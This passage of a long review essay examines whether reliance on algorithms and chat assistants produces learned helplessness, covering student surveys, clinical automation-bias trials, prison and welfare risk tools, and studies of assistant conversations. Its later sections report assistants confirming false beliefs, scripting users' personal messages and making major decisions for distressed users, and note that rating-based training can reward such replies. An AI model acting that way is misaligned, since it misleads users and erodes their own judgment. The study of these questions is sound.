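Some of the correlation, however, may come from overlap between the questionnaires. One of the dependence statements was that other people had told the student she couldn't work or think without AI, and a student who feels academically helpless would probably agree with that. Cui and Khan checked statistically that the two scales were distinct, but students answered both in the same sitting, so a gloomy mood could have raised both scores.

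Cui and Khan suggest that AI could produce helplessness without failure, as students who get good results with it gradually conclude that their own thinking is not the source of their success. Earlier helplessness researchers disagreed about this kind of unearned success. But the survey did not test whether the students had succeeded or what they credited for it. Its statement about performance that never improves describes a failing student, and someone whose AI-written essays earn good marks would have little reason to agree with it.

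The survey also cannot show whether dependence comes before helplessness. In Cui and Khan's model, dependence leads to helplessness, which lowers enjoyment of learning. If dependence affects enjoyment only through helplessness, the correlation between dependence and enjoyment should be roughly the product of their correlations with helplessness, 0.58 × −0.51 = −0.30. The actual correlation was −0.28, so the model fits well.

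If helplessness comes first, students who feel that studying is useless turn to AI and also enjoy learning less. The predicted correlation between dependence and enjoyment is again 0.58 × −0.51 = −0.30, so this model fits equally well. No statistical analysis of these three correlations can distinguish between the two explanations. Cui and Khan accept that the direction is uncertain, but in their conclusion they still describe dependence as harming motivation by creating helplessness.

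Ayyildiz (2026), in *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students*, surveyed 650 undergraduates and treated helplessness as a cause of AI use rather than an effect. In this model, students who feel incompetent become helpless, then lonely in their studies, and then turn to an assistant that never shows impatience or judges them in front of others. All the proposed links were statistically significant, as they were in Cui and Khan's model. Yilmaz (2026), in *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity*, also treats helplessness as a predictor, in this case of 1,045 students' tendency to cheat, but suggests that quick solutions from AI may in turn deepen helplessness.

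A study by Azeem and Abbas looks better suited to showing the direction of cause and effect because they surveyed the same 326 business students at three Pakistani universities three times. Dolan (2025), in *Too much ChatGPT?*, reports that the students described their personalities first, then their use of AI, and finally their self-efficacy, helplessness and grades. Students who used AI more reported lower self-efficacy and more helplessness, and had slightly lower grades.

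But the researchers measured helplessness only in the last round. A student who had felt helpless since her first term, and had started using ChatGPT because of it, would report heavy use in the second round and helplessness in the third, just like a student whom ChatGPT had made helpless. To tell these cases apart, the study would have needed to measure both helplessness and AI use in at least two rounds and test whether one predicted later changes in the other. The grades raise a similar problem, because a cumulative average includes courses that students finished before the researchers asked about their AI use.

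In a survey of 758 Chinese university students, Li, Zhou and colleagues found that self-efficacy was higher among those who depended on AI, contrary to earlier studies and their own expectations. They suggest that confident students may use AI deliberately to get more done, and that AI may give some students an inflated idea of their abilities.

This result is weak evidence against the idea that dependence always goes with helplessness. The paper gives the correlation as 0.287, 0.291 and 0.092 in different places, and the smallest is close to zero. The questionnaire also measured general confidence in handling difficulties. A student can be confident about life and still believe that working on her essays is pointless, or the other way round.

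### Whether people defer more next time

The surveys come closest to testing the fourth premise, but they measure how dependent people say they are, not whether they accept or reject advice. Liu and colleagues observed behaviour, but they never returned the assistant after removing it, so their experiments cannot show whether people who had become less persistent would then have relied on it more.

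Liu and colleagues expect reliance on AI to reinforce itself, because each task a person hands over makes unaided work feel slower and more tiring, which makes handing over the next one more attractive. Margondai and colleagues also expect reliance to reinforce itself. They propose that people who hand over their thinking for long enough lose some of the ability to take it back, and may eventually come to prefer dependence. They present no new data and offer this as a theory to test.

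In either account, people would defer more over time without believing that their effort is useless. After a year with good software, a doctor might find heart traces tedious, or read them more slowly, but still be sure that a careful reading helps. To confirm the fourth premise, researchers would therefore have to show both that deference increased and that a belief about effort caused the increase.

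### The missing experiment

No experiment appears to have made people helpless and then measured how often they deferred to an algorithm. A researcher could do this with existing methods by combining the three groups from the original helplessness experiments with a task from research on advice.

In the first part, people would judge a series of cases with a recommendation on the screen. After each case, they would see the decision and whether it was right.

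| Group | First part | What the group controls |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Judges 40 cases with recommendations | Its answers become the decisions |
| Yoked | Sees the same cases, recommendations and results as a partner in the control group | Its answers change nothing |
| Untrained | Does an unrelated task of the same length | Not applicable |

People in the yoked group would be like workers whose objections nobody acts on. As with the dogs, each would have the same experience as her partner but no control over it.

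The second part should look like a separate study, with a new task and a new algorithm, and should pay people for each right answer. *Adapting to the algorithm* describes a suitable task, in which people judge whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right and can consult an algorithm they know is right 70% of the time. The researcher could adjust the dots so that people get about 85% right when they look carefully and 60% when they barely look. Deferring would then earn people more than barely looking but less than looking carefully, so helpless people would lose money by giving up.

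Before this part begins, participants would estimate their chance of being right if they tried hard and if they hardly tried. The difference between the two estimates is the contingency they perceive. Someone who answers 85% and 60% thinks effort raises their chance by 25 percentage points, while someone who answers 62% and 60% thinks it makes almost no difference. The researcher would then record how long people look at the dots, how often they consult the algorithm and how often they follow it when it is wrong.

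If the fourth premise is true, the yoked group should see less point in effort, look at the dots for less time and defer more than the other groups. If it defers more but still believes that effort helps, fatigue or annoyance is a better explanation. It might instead defer less, because people who have just been ignored for half an hour may want to decide something for themselves. Some earlier experiments found that people tried harder after a loss of control.

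The untrained group would show whether losing control raised deference or having control lowered it, but it would not settle the dispute about whether passivity is learned or the default response. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment, and researchers could tell the theories apart only by silencing part of the rats' brains.

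A second version could test whether unearned success causes helplessness. Half of the pairs would see mostly right decisions in the first part, and the other half mostly wrong ones. If the yoked group became helpless only after wrong decisions, good software would be an unlikely cause, because its users mostly see good results. If right decisions had the same effect, that would be the first direct support for Cui and Khan's account.

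The experiment would have to be much larger than the early ones, which put eight people in each group. If the effect were as small as the difference in problems solved in Liu and colleagues' second experiment (d = 0.20), each group would need about 390 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Before it starts, the researcher should also measure how much control participants think they have over their lives. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025), summarizing Hiroto's experiment, notes that students who believed in their own control kept trying longer while the noise was inescapable. Some participants should do the second part a week later, because a reluctance to try that disappears overnight could not explain how a doctor changes over months of shifts.

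## Deference in hospitals, courts, welfare offices and the armed forces

Most of these experiments used students or online workers with little to lose. Professionals know their work better than these participants knew their tasks, and their mistakes do more harm, so they should be harder to mislead. But the organisations they work for can give them hundreds of cases a day, discipline them for disagreeing with the software, or reverse their decisions. If people who work with algorithms do lose control over outcomes, it should happen in these workplaces.

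### Doctors with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan took part in the randomized trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical references. Half of the doctors had access to six sound recommendations, while the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six available to the others.

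Doctors given sound recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose recommendations included errors. Graders who did not know which advice each doctor had received scored the first group's diagnostic reasoning at 84.9% on average and the second group's at 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points for putting the right diagnosis first and 14.0 points for diagnostic reasoning.

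These averages cover all six cases, although only three had wrong advice. If the errors affected only those three, doctors still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of them. Many doctors may not have read the advice. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on participants who didn't consult it, they lowered accuracy on the three cases by about 41 percentage points among those who did.

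Every doctor in the trial could consult the AI, so part of the gap may reflect how much the sound advice helped. If unaided doctors would have been right in 75% of these cases, good advice raised accuracy to about 90% and bad advice lowered it to about 62%, and only the drop is a harm. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals did have a baseline, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

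The trial also had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but not whether the training helped. The doctors had more than twelve minutes for each case, so they were under little time pressure.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

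### How much experience protects

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Errors when the suggestion was right | Errors when the suggestion was wrong |
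|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 20.3% | 80.2% |
| Moderate | 18.7% | 75.2% |
| Very experienced | 17.7% | 54.5% |

(These are the published accuracy rates subtracted from 100%.)

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more often than the others, but still made mistakes on more than half of the images. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made an image look more suspicious than it was. Caution may partly explain this, since an unnecessary test is usually a smaller mistake than a missed cancer.

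The radiologists also rejected about one in five of the AI's correct suggestions. If the rates in the table apply to the 40 later mammograms, the inexperienced group got about 62% right and the very experienced group about 71%, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than if they had copied every suggestion because they rejected more than twice as many correct suggestions as wrong ones.

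The experiment doesn't show how often radiologists make errors in practice because, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate. The radiologists also never rated the same images unaided, so they might have made some of the errors in the last column anyway.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids that last problem. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI findings and once without. On some scans, the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel). Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false alarm on the screen. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

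Experience seems to have protected these readers completely but the mammography readers only partly. With so few readers at each level, though, one unusually stubborn specialist could account for much of the difference. Both studies also used far more wrong advice than a hospital would tolerate from its software. The pathologists described earlier, who used a working AI, rarely changed a right judgment to a wrong one.

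Evidence from working clinics is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's report on their patients. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell their clinical notes from those of doctors who received no report. The paper describes this as compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. The result does make a large change in their decisions unlikely. But if the chatbot usually recommended what the doctors would have done anyway, they could have copied its conclusions without their notes looking any different.

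### Prison officials who almost always agree

Public agencies rarely plant errors in the software's output to test whether staff notice them. They may record how often staff change the software's answer, and critics often cite this override rate as evidence of blind deference.

Catalonia's prisons have used the RisCanvi algorithm since 2009. Staff interview inmates about every six months and enter between 10 and 43 risk factors. A formula then rates the risk of several outcomes, including violence in prison and reoffending, and prisons use the ratings when deciding on leave, transfers and parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that about 750 people work with the system every day, including about 100 "validators" who confirm or change its rating.

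Officials in the Catalan justice system seldom change the risk level that the RisCanvi algorithm assigns to an inmate. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Saura and Aragó which found that officials disagree with the algorithm 3.2% of the time. Jordi Camps, an official in the system, told AlgorithmWatch that officials and the algorithm agree "in 95% of cases, if not more". Agudo and colleagues contrast this agreement with official data in which only 18% of the inmates whom RisCanvi classed as high risk went on to reoffend, a figure that staff don't see on the screen.

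This sounds as if officials approve advice that is wrong four times out of five, but most of the advice is not a high-risk rating. The error rates in Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the algorithm, make it possible to work out a fuller picture. In its data on violent reoffending, 6.8% of released inmates reoffended. The full version of RisCanvi rated as high risk 27.7% of those who did and 9.9% of those who did not. For 1,000 inmates, that gives roughly these numbers:

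| RisCanvi's rating | Reoffended violently | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 93 | 112 |
| Low or medium | 49 | 839 | 888 |

Only 17% of the high ratings were followed by a violent offence, close to the figure Agudo and colleagues quote. Yet 858 of the 1,000 ratings were correct, if low and medium both count as predicting no such offence. An official who accepted almost all of them would rarely seem wrong.

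Officials who changed 3.2% of the ratings would change 32. Even if they changed only high ratings given to people who would not reoffend, 61 such ratings would remain, and officials can't know in advance which 61 these are. The high ratings also carry some information, because 17% is two and a half times the average risk. A high rating is an estimate of risk, so it isn't necessarily wrong when an inmate stays out of trouble. The inmate may do so partly because the rating led to closer supervision.

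The quality of RisCanvi's advice is disputed. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of its creators, defended it against a critical audit by the organisation Eticas, arguing that it reduces errors about whom to release and has changed substantially since 2015, the year of Eticas's data (Euronews, 2024). Dribia found no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version, but also found that a newer model could identify more of the people who reoffend.

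An agreement rate also leaves out everyone without a rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 Catalan prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Some had never been assessed, and others had assessments that had expired after six months.

### What a low override rate can mean

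From 2014, Poland's job centres used a questionnaire and a scoring formula to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. The foundation's explanations included staff's lack of time, their fear of how supervisors would react, and their belief that the computer was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

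Martínez Cristóbal claims that VioGén, a Spanish police system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, and RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgment because of automation bias. An override rate cannot establish this, because three hypothetical welfare offices could each override 3% of 1,000 recommendations for different reasons.

| Office | Accuracy of the system | Cases where staff disagree | Recommendations they override | Why they override so few |
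|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 97% | 30 | 30 | There is little to correct |
| East | 80% | 30 | 30 | They rarely form a view of their own |
| South | 80% | 150 | 30 | Each override takes an hour of paperwork |

Only the staff in the East office are deferring without much thought. Staff in the South office disagree with the system five times as often as they override it, and a shorter form would help them much more than better judgment would.

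Several kinds of data would distinguish the three offices. Outcomes would show how accurate the system is, which would set the North office apart from the other two. If staff recorded their own answers to a random sample of cases before seeing the recommendations, the disagreements in the South office would become visible. Logs of which documents staff opened would show whether those in the East office had looked at the cases at all. An office could also simplify its override procedure and see whether staff override the system more often.

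Researchers can also study deference using cases with a known answer. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, showed 23 health professionals ten invented patients with cancer and COVID-19, along with a hospital tool's advice on whether to admit them. The tool bases its advice only on how severe the COVID-19 is, so it wrongly recommended sending home two patients who needed admission because of their cancer treatment. A professional who understood this limit had good grounds to overrule the tool in those two cases only.

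Prisons and welfare offices often lack even data on outcomes. Dribia recommends that Catalonia start systematically recording whether the inmates it assesses reoffend. Some outcomes can't be observed, such as what the people Kentucky judges kept in jail would have done if released.

Override counts can also miss disagreement. The staff who use RisCanvi enter the risk factors themselves, and many of these call for judgment. A staff member who expects a rating she thinks is unfair could score a borderline factor differently and then accept the result, and the records would show agreement.

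An average override rate can also hide differences in who benefits. In an experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, summarised by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, people showed no general automation bias but followed negative advice more readily when it was about someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Agudo and colleagues describe a similar result by Green and Chen, whose participants complied more with high-risk predictions about Black defendants and low-risk predictions about white defendants. Staff in an office might therefore override the algorithm often enough overall but correct its mistakes mainly for people they already favour.

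The best field evidence that professionals can catch an algorithm's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used a technical fault that had made the system display some wrong scores to study how workers responded. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

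The call workers did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores did not fit what they knew about the family. They had heard the caller's account and could look up records themselves, whereas radiologists reading a mammogram have little except the image that the AI has supposedly analysed too. Having separate information probably matters more than being a professional, although the two settings differ in many other ways.

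### Seconds per case

Staff can't use what they know about a case if they never look at it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx had first picked out claims whose test or treatment did not match the insurer's list of accepted diagnoses. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that the doctors approved the refusals in batches.

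Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Patients could still face a bill. The 300,000 refusals took an average of 1.2 seconds each, or 100 hours in total. No doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so most of the refusals, at least, received no individual medical judgment.

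The figures from military targeting are less certain. In 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system they said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to these sources, officers early in the war often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

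The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition. The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers rather than a published log, so it is testimony about common practice and cannot establish an average.

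If the testimony is accurate, the check could catch very few errors. Checking that a target is male reveals a mistake when the system has marked a woman, but not when it has marked the wrong man. People in the drone simulation described earlier had time to form their own view before abandoning it, but an officer with 20 seconds to check only whether the target is male may not form one at all.

In both examples, the organisation had largely determined the level of deference before anyone reviewed a file. A reviewer who has to clear hundreds of files in an afternoon may believe in careful reading and be good at it. Her attitude to algorithms would explain little about why she approves what the system proposes, and advising her to be more critical would barely change what she does.

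### When objecting achieves nothing

An organisation can also discourage objections by ignoring, reversing or punishing them. If it ignores or reverses a worker's objections, she loses control over the result. If it punishes her for objecting, she may still be able to change the result, but she is worse off for doing so.

A clerk at a job centre may notice that the software has put someone in the wrong profile, a mistake that will stand unless she objects. The contingency between objecting and a correct decision is 0.9 in an office where supervisors accept nine objections out of ten, and 0.1 in one where they accept one out of ten. If an objection takes half an hour to write, she spends about 33 minutes for each mistake she corrects in the first office and five hours in the second, where she could reasonably object only to the most serious mistakes.

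An office might accept every objection but mark the clerk down for each one. The contingency is 1, because the person gets the right profile whenever the clerk objects. The clerk also has complete control over the penalty, because she can avoid it by staying silent. If she keeps quiet to protect her job, she is more like the dogs that could stop the shocks than the yoked dogs.

In 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted, and that employees who strayed from this target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was only a guide to the care a patient might need and did not decide coverage. If STAT's account is right, the staff had a strong reason to follow the algorithm even when they were sure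 it was wrong and a longer stay would help.

Panoptykon's explanations for the silence of Polish job-centre staff do not point to helplessness either. A clerk who lacks time, fears a supervisor and trusts the computer to be objective may see an objection as difficult, risky and unnecessary, but could still believe that it would change the decision. Call workers in Pennsylvania overrode wrong scores even though they needed approval, so an obstacle does not always stop people from objecting.

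van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, argues that practitioners begin to doubt their own clinical judgment when it diverges from an algorithm's recommendation. The paper is a commentary that draws largely on research in medicine, and it presents no new data. What it describes is a loss of self-efficacy, which need not amount to helplessness.

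The people whom an algorithm rates may have the least control. AlgorithmWatch reports that an inmate would find it very hard to appeal against a RisCanvi rating, because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker and the algorithm as only a source of information. The formula also uses age, gender and nationality, which good behaviour can't change. Other factors do concern conduct, so an inmate who concluded that good behaviour was pointless would be overstating the case. Still, he has less control than the official who confirms his rating with a click, which puts him closer to the position of the yoked dogs.

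Researchers do not appear to have studied workers whose organisation kept reversing their overrides, then tested whether those workers also stopped objecting in a setting where objections worked. Without such a study, workers' silence in the original organisation could reflect either learned helplessness or an accurate judgement that objecting there would change nothing.

An office could provide the missing evidence by changing its rules. If it began to accept well-founded objections, stopped penalising them and told its staff so, those who had correctly judged that objecting was useless or risky should start to object again within weeks. Helpless staff would stay silent, or would object once, succeed, and then go back to approving whatever the system recommended, much as some of the yoked dogs gave up again after a successful jump.

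## What people hand over to chat assistants, and how assistants respond

The software in the emergency department gives one kind of recommendation about one kind of case, whether or not the doctor wants it. With a chat assistant, she chooses when to ask and can ask about almost anything, including her own life. After a bad run of night shifts, she might ask it whether to leave her job, and then have it write the resignation letter.

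It is harder to tell whether this kind of deference is a mistake. A hospital can count how often its software is right about admissions, but nobody can do the same for advice about resigning, because the right answer depends partly on what the doctor wants. The assistant also relies on what she tells it, so if she describes only her worst shifts, it will base its advice on those. A follow rate doesn't measure how often people ask for advice, so someone who consults an assistant about every meal can have the same rate as someone who consults it twice a year.

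### What real conversations contain

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude, in one week of December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the four authors. Outsiders can reuse the published rating instructions, but they cannot check the ratings because the conversations are private.

Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as harmful in itself. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. A small language model first discarded conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

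- Reality distortion: the assistant confirms or encourages false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion: the user lets the assistant decide what is right or wrong.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve personal values.

On the action distortion scale, asking "should I send this now?" is mild, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. Having the assistant do one's homework doesn't count unless the topic involves values, so people who copied answers to fraction problems in Liu and colleagues' experiments would have scored zero.

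Severe ratings were rare. The most common was for reality distortion, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe ratings for each of the other two risks were less common, but still occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. Moderate ratings were more common, especially in conversations about private life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate rating for one of the risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

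The rates for severe cases are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise. They compared the model's ratings with a person's on 50 conversations, and the two matched exactly 74% of the time and within one level 96% of the time. But 50 conversations are too few to rule out that the model wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 100 of the conversations that passed the first filter, and those errors alone would produce a rate of about 0.07%.

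They also rated how far users treated the assistant as an authority above themselves. Most users who qualified treated it as an expert or mentor. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some may have been playing a role. To qualify, users had to say outright that the assistant's judgment was better than theirs. Someone who asked for help with 20 decisions but never said this did not qualify, so the rating is a poor guide to how many people defer without saying so.

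### Scripts for personal messages

The clearest examples of deference involve personal messages. In one group of conversations, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, and the assistant told them the exact wording, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before replying. Users accepted the text with little or no change and came back for the next message, sometimes more than 100 times in one conversation.

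Sharma and colleagues write that users "appear to" use such scripts verbatim. This caution is necessary because a transcript may show a user answering "perfect, I'll send this", but not what she sent. She might have rewritten the message or not sent it at all. The paper's quotations are also not users' exact words, because a language model wrote the summaries and composed typical phrases to protect privacy.

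Some users returned to say that they had sent a message the assistant had drafted and regretted it because it did not sound like them. Sharma and colleagues found signs of such regretted actions in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million. They regard this as a lower limit, since people who regret a message may never tell the assistant, or may do so in a later conversation that the study did not connect to the first. People who were happy with the result may not have reported back either, so the transcripts cannot show how often using the assistant's draft turned out well.

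### Distress, urgency and the rise over time

The common account is about people who are rushed or unsure. The conversation study rates users' distress, which it calls vulnerability, and counts acute crises, major upheavals and isolation. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations were rated at least moderate for one of the three risks.

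This fits the idea that people in distress hand over more, but the link could have other explanations. People in a crisis tend to ask about relationships and health, where the risk ratings are higher anyway. The same model also rated distress and risk from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could have raised both ratings.

None of the ratings recorded whether the user faced a deadline, so the study cannot show whether people hand over more decisions when they are short of time. The instructions for rating action distortion cover urgency only in the assistant's replies, where "right now, you should" counts as a warning sign.

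Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate risk rating rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The share also rose within the personal topics where the risk was highest, so a shift towards those topics cannot fully explain the increase.

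The cause of the increase is unknown. Anthropic released new models shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase built up over several months. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Improvements to the assistant could also produce such a rise by themselves. Suppose 1,000 people rate a conversation one month, 600 of them because the assistant failed at a task and 20 after a worrying personal exchange. If the assistant improves and only 100 people complain about failures, the total falls to 500 and the worrying share doubles from 2% to 4%, although the number of worrying exchanges is still 20.

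### Young adults on their own dependence

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people online, all aged 18 to 25, living in the United States and using chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. Participants described dependence as using a chatbot constantly and for everything, using it to save time, and handing over learning, decisions or emotional problems to it.

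People who felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, while others used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the groups. Some participants said they struggled to make a decision without first talking to a chatbot.

Several people had lost confidence. One wondered whether they really had the skills they thought they had or only "false security from my chatbot usage". Another wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", but added that they knew they could learn new things without one. This is closer to low self-efficacy than to learned helplessness as the theory defines it, because the person still believed that effort would work and only found it more intimidating to begin.

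A programmer's reason had more to do with workload. They felt pressure to move faster and thought that spending hours on a problem without help was no longer a good use of time. They had also noticed their coding skills weakening. On the earlier checklist, this looks like saved effort followed by lost skill. People who felt dependent on chatbots also strongly agreed that they used them to improve their abilities, which someone who thought effort was useless would have little reason to do.

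These accounts can help show what people mean by dependence, but they can't establish how it affects them. Milton and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, and questions about dependence may have prompted people to look for signs of it. The researchers also recruited some participants through a company newsletter for interns, who may be under unusual pressure to work quickly.

Respondents who felt dependent mostly disagreed with statements from existing dependence questionnaires, which are based on addiction research and include statements about, for example, whether losing access would be unbearable. A survey using these questionnaires could miss someone who feels calm without a chatbot but no longer trusts her own decisions.

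### How assistants respond

Whether a person hands over a decision depends partly on whether the assistant will make it. Developers shape this behaviour with people's ratings of replies, and often with written rules such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Training on ratings can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In the data that Sharma and colleagues used to study change over time, conversations rated at least moderate risk received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was far lower when users showed regret about something they had done on the assistant's advice, but most people rate a conversation before they know the outcome.

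*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on six behaviours that should support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately through her own actions. For each behaviour, a language model wrote messages from imaginary users, and the researchers selected 500. A second model graded each assistant's reply, starting at 10 points and deducting points for listed faults. The table gives the average scores of 25 models released in 2024 and 2025.

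| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Leaves out a crucial fact | Asks for it | 24% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Holds an odd value, such as buying only hexagonal furniture | Helps without trying to change it | 42% |
| Correct Misinformation | Includes one false statement | Corrects it | 40% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major decision | Leaves the decision to the user | 39% |
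| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | Guides without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Treats the assistant as a friend or therapist, for example | Explains its limits and suggests a person | 33% |

("Defer" in the fourth behaviour means that the assistant leaves the decision to the user, so a high score there means less deference by the user.)

The messages about important decisions resemble the situation in the common account. Every imaginary user is exhausted or upset, gives a reason to doubt her own judgment, and says or implies that she will do what the assistant decides. Some also face a deadline, including one who has four days to choose between two operations for breast cancer. The typical reply expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation. Scores ranged from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to 81% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

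Sturgeon and colleagues later ran 600 of the tests on nine models from 2026. Across all six behaviours, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71%. The other seven, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, scored between 31% and 44%.

The 2026 tests also showed how easily a company that builds a product on one of these models can change the model's behaviour. Before the user's message, the researchers gave each model a short instruction. In one version, they told it to support the user's autonomy and not to take control of important decisions. In the other, they told it to follow requests directly and leave out unnecessary caveats. On important decisions, the nine models scored an average of 30 percentage points higher with the autonomy instruction. The difference was 51 points for DeepSeek V3.2 but only 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

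Each test consists of a single message and a single reply, and no real person acts on the advice, so a high score does not prove that a reply helped anyone. People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people graded a sample of the replies, each person's scores agreed only weakly with the others' average (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Sturgeon and colleagues say that developers should not treat the scores as a target, and that some users may reasonably prefer an assistant that scores lower.

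### Ten minutes to decide

An invented example shows why someone might prefer a direct recommendation. A woman pays €900 a month in rent. A letting agent has offered her a similar flat for €800 on a one-year lease that starts in a month, and she has ten minutes left to accept. She tells a chat assistant that she likes the flats equally, cares only about the money and is too tired to think, and writes, "just tell me what to do".

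Moving would save a tenant €1,200 over the year if her current lease requires one month's notice. If it requires three, she would pay both rents for two months, which would cost an extra €1,800 and leave her €600 worse off. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it requires one month. The lease is in her email, so she could check in two minutes.

The assistant could reply in at least three ways.

| Reply | What she then does | Average result |
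|---|---|---|
| "Take it." | Accepts | Saves €660 |
| "Only you can decide this. What matters most to you?" | Runs out of time and stays | Saves nothing |
| "Take it, because it saves €1,200 over the year. But first check that your notice period is one month." | Checks, and accepts only if it is | Saves €840 |

The bare answer does what she asked and leaves her better off, on average, than missing the deadline. If she couldn't check the lease, it would be good advice. But it gives her no way to notice a mistake, so if the assistant has misread the rent or overlooked the notice period, she will probably find out only after signing.

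The case for refusing to decide is stronger than the table suggests. The assistant knows only what she has typed, and she will have to live with the result. If assistants habitually decide for tired people, those people could also start asking about everything, as some of the young adults described. She might also use the remaining minutes to decide well by herself, in which case the refusal does her no harm. But when time is running out, refusing favours whatever happens if she does nothing. A person who can't think clearly may also just follow her first hunch.

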